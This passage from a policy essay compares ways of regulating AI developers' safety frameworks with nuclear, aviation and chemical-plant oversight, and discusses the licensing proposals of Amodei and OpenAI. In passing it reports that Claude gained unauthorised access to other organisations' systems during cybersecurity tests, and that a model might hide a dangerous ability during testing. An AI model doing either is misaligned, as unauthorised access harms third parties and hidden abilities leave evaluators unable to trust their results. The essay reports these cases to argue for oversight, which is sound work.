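The hardest objection to answer is the speed of AI progress. In the four years before Amodei wrote *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading developers' software. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents the results of METR's tests on public models. METR published its review of Anthropic's automated research section on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July cut-off for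 the models it covered.

This is a bigger problem for approving models than for approving frameworks, which developers revise only a few times a year. The FDA's change control plans also show that a regulator can approve a method of updating a product without having to review each update. But a framework can go out of date while its text stays the same, and a reviewer who reads only the revisions would miss this.

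Older industries also had time to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible, and that a model might hide a dangerous ability during testing. The NRC was able to tighten its oversight after Millstone, but an AI regulator might not have the chance to do the same after a serious failure.

### Duties that need no licence

Still, a developer can classify its changes, record its reasons and publish them without a licence. A legislature can require these steps without judging whether the original framework was any good. OSHA already requires some of them at chemical plants, and SB 53 requires some of them from AI developers.

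Expecting an outside review can help a company find problems before the reviewer does, even if the reviewer has no legal power. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff were gathering records to share with METR, which had no power to order any of this work, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. These records led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

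The industrial record is less encouraging when nobody outside the company reads the paperwork. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery, for example, kept certifying a start-up procedure that operators weren't following. By contrast, NRC staff who audited nuclear licensees' non-binding commitments generally found that the licensees managed them adequately. The audits may have helped, but the licensees also knew that the NRC could turn a commitment into a licence condition. So the comparison doesn't show that disclosure and audits would work as well for a company without a licence.

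Some researchers think even audits are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify. She wants companies to disclose the underlying evidence so that the field can develop standards. This is a good argument against treating an auditor's approval as proof of safety. It applies less to framework revisions, because an auditor can check whether a commitment has changed from "will" to "may" without measuring risk.

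### Proposals for a power to say no

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licences for the most capable models as one way to enforce safety standards. Safety cases would fit such a system well, because a regulator that had accepted one could compare later changes with the approved argument.

AI companies have now made their own proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also let the government block risky training and require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

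The blocking power would be a big step towards a licence, but its value depends on how much evidence the government would need to use it. Anthropic had already shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

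On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The NRC restricts changes to calculation methods because reactor operators face a similar temptation to switch to a method that gives more favorable results.

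Both plans focus on when a developer may build or use a stronger model. Neither would be enough to control later changes unless it also stopped the developer from weakening the safeguards that earned it permission. Suppose a company passes one of OpenAI's limits by promising that two people will approve every transfer of a model's weights. That promise would protect very little if the company could drop it a month later without asking.

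David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes companies shaping rules for their own benefit, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable, because the nuclear industry wrote much of the guidance on which reactor changes need approval, and aviation companies cast nearly all the votes on the proposed rules for modified aircraft. But letting each developer approve its own framework gives the industry even more control, so the objection is a stronger argument against letting Anthropic write the law than against having a law.

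Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The politics may soon change, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have called for AI legislation. But Trump has dismissed such calls, and Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a bill could meet resistance from the White House.
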